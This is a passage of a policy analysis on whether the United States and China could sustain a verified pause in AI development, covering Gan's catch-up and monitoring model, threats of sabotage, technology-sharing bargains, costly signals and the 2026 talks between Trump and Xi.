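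The leader starts six months ahead. Both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, and both keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. These ideas close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so they help less and less as the follower gets closer. If *u* is the ratio of borrowed to original progress when the leader stops, *δ* is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month, and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

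catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

A follower that gets 80% of its progress from the leader (*u* = 4) needs about twice the length of the original lead to catch a stationary leader. In Gan's full calibration, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader and takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

This 12-month catch-up time shrinks during the pause, although the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner. It takes 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later.

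Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breach. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1 if its rival finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. The less time the rival has to catch up, the harder inspectors have to work to keep the chance at 32%. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, because that is how much more it gets when both pause than when both race.

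| Months into the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Gain over racing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain falls to zero at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth.

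| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can be supported |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research lowers the chance of a disaster during the pause, which makes pausing more valuable and cheating less tempting. The 31.8-month figure is close to the end of the planned three-year pause. Beyond that point, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

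Agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no pause could begin at the standard cost of monitoring. A pause could begin at half that cost, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

The time left to catch up shrinks because the countries keep adding chips. If they also agreed to freeze their computing power, they would remove that cause, though better algorithms could still shorten the time. Outsiders can count chips better than they can detect training runs, so a freeze might be easier to verify than the pause itself. But both countries would lose the ordinary income that new data centres bring.

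The calibration is illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values assigned to governments. The dates are very sensitive to these values. The main example assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of disaster. Along the paths of the underlying scenario, the risk is 80%, and at first the leader would rather leave cheating unanswered than resume the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can then be supported only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where the risk is 28%, the pause can be supported only until month 0.1.

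The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. In the calibration, a leader that paused for the full three years would still reach the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. If only that final level matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating, and an agreement could last much longer.

The cost of monitoring includes only resources and leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. If the secrets inspectors might learn were worth 0.3 to either country, the pause would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If they were worth more than 0.64, the pause could not begin.

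Deterring a breach also takes less monitoring than reassuring a nervous government. If monitoring has a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, a rival gains nothing on average by cheating, but one that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause and cost about 5.2, more than the 1.5 each country gains from the pause.

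### Threats of sabotage

A government that can't verify its rivals' restraint might threaten to disrupt any of their AI projects that came close to a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. They argue that states could sabotage a threatening AI project fairly easily, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that the prospect of sabotage already discourages bids for dominance. The threat would lower *p*, the chance of a rival's breakthrough, whereas investing as a hedge reduces the loss if a breakthrough happens.

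Critics have mainly pointed out that nobody can be sure from outside how close an AI project is to a breakthrough, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also questioned whether rivals would know how much progress would provoke sabotage and whether sabotage would set a project back for long.

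Sabotage requires much stronger evidence than a hedge does. In the running example, a secret programme has a 20% chance of causing a loss of $10,000 billion, so stopping it completely would save $2,000 billion on average. If retaliation would cost the attacker $1,000 billion whether or not the programme existed, an attack would make sense only when the programme was more than 50% likely to exist, while the $50 billion hedge is worth buying at 8.3%. A 25% chance, as in the earlier false-alarm example, would therefore justify the hedge but not an attack.

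The threat of sabotage could also make observation less reliable. A government that expects sabotage has reason to move its work to smaller or disguised sites and to build spares, which a rival could mistake for an attempt to win. Besides threatening sabotage, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend investing in national competitiveness, including domestic chip production, so their strategy would keep much of the investment that serves as a hedge.

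### Sharing technology with a rival that stays out

The leader could instead make it worthwhile for the laggard to give up the race. Money is a poor way to do this. The laggard could take a single payment and race anyway, and it would expect regular payments to stop once it had fallen too far behind to be a threat. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share technology rather than money. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

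In one model, the leading country shares an older discovery with the laggard each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing if the leader stops sharing, and this threat keeps the leader sharing. The laggard gets better technology without paying for the research, and both countries avoid the accidents that a second research programme might cause.

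When the prize for winning is large, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share. In one example, the laggard prefers to race if it is one discovery behind and the leader prefers to race if it is three or more ahead, so they reach a bargain only when the gap is two.

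Stafford and Trager find that such bargains do not need perfect monitoring, because minor cheating by the laggard does the leader little harm. They think large-scale cheating would require visible hiring and purchases. This is less reassuring if a training run can fit inside an ordinary data centre, as Kimi K2.5's could. Sharing general AI research could also help the laggard with the project it has renounced. Safety methods would be safer to share, and they would serve the same purpose as Gan's matched safety research.

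The two countries also need similar beliefs about the gap. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CAISI and Epoch AI had measured gaps of seven or eight months between the two countries' released models. A country that overestimates its lead will see less reason to share, and Trump said he was "not looking to open it up".

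### Costly signals of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how a country can try to reassure its rival by giving something up. A sacrifice is more convincing than a promise if a country that planned to race would lose too much by making it.

Suppose a country values its rival's trust at 30 units. By pausing publicly, a country that had no wish to race would lose 10, and one that did would lose 60. Only the first would pause, so the rival could take a pause as evidence that the country did not wish to race. But if the second country could close its best-known site and continue elsewhere in secret, it might lose only 20. It would then expect to gain from faking a pause if the chance of discovery was below one-third. Signals such as a public pause therefore reduce the need for monitoring but do not replace it.

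The best signals are easy to see and slow to reverse. Cancelling a large data centre is both, because rivals can check the site by satellite and rebuilding would take years. OpenAI lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but rivals could learn very little from this about what the company was still doing with the model internally. Soviet officials likewise could not verify President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

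### Proposals and talks in 2026

Amodei proposed slowing AI development by having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, companies coordinate their pace, and governments cooperate globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see unreleased models, which no outsider can do now. But they could monitor only companies that let them in, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies.

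Employees of AI companies have also published an open letter. A letter can ask for verification, but its signatories can't inspect a foreign laboratory.

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. The plan leaves several years to develop the missing verification methods. Its five-year pause would be more than three times as long as Gan's main example could support.

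After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. (The American statement used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".) The wording in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) covers exchanging views and setting up the channel, but does not mention inspections or limits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Trump said the same weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

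The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and officials were relying on direct contact. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next talks would cover ways for the two governments to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Shared tests could help them agree on how dangerous the technology is, but would not reveal what either country was building.

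Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

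Neither the September announcements nor the reported understanding in Shenzhen includes verification. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because an inspector would have to watch command systems at work, which are among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The rule would also not limit what either country develops.

The United States and China continued to compete around the time of the meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a move that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. The United States and nine partners had also just signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen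 even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. A channel for incidents could still prevent an accident or false alarm from becoming a crisis, but it gives neither government a reason to cut its investment.

### Keeping a smaller hedge inside an agreement

A government that signed a verified agreement might still want some insurance, because the rival could cheat or the agreement could collapse. Suppose an agreement lowers the annual chance of a rival's breakthrough from 2% to 0.5%. The $50 billion hedge is then worth only $15 billion, so the government should drop it. But a $4 billion hedge that saved 10% of the loss would be worth $5 billion, which is still more than it cost.

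Investing as a hedge can also help sustain an agreement. In Gan's model, the threat to resume development deters cheating, and that threat depends on having people and equipment ready. The agreement lasts until month 18.9 if the leader can restart at once, but only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. The bargain Stafford and Trager describe also depends on the laggard keeping its ability to race.

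The same preparations can shorten the time the other side has to respond. If both countries filled their reserves so quickly that computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would again end at month 10.9, erasing the gain from an instant restart. Chips therefore need an agreed ceiling. Secure networks, safety research and better detection need no such limit, because they protect a country without helping it break out.

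Even a modest hedge threatens the agreement if it is secret. If inspectors find an undeclared cluster of chips, they can't tell whether its owner meant it as insurance or as the start of a breach, and the rival would be wise to prepare for a breach. If a country instead declares its reserve, lets inspectors count the chips, and keeps them switched off or doing work the inspectors can check, it gets nearly the same protection and gives its rival much less reason to build a secret reserve.
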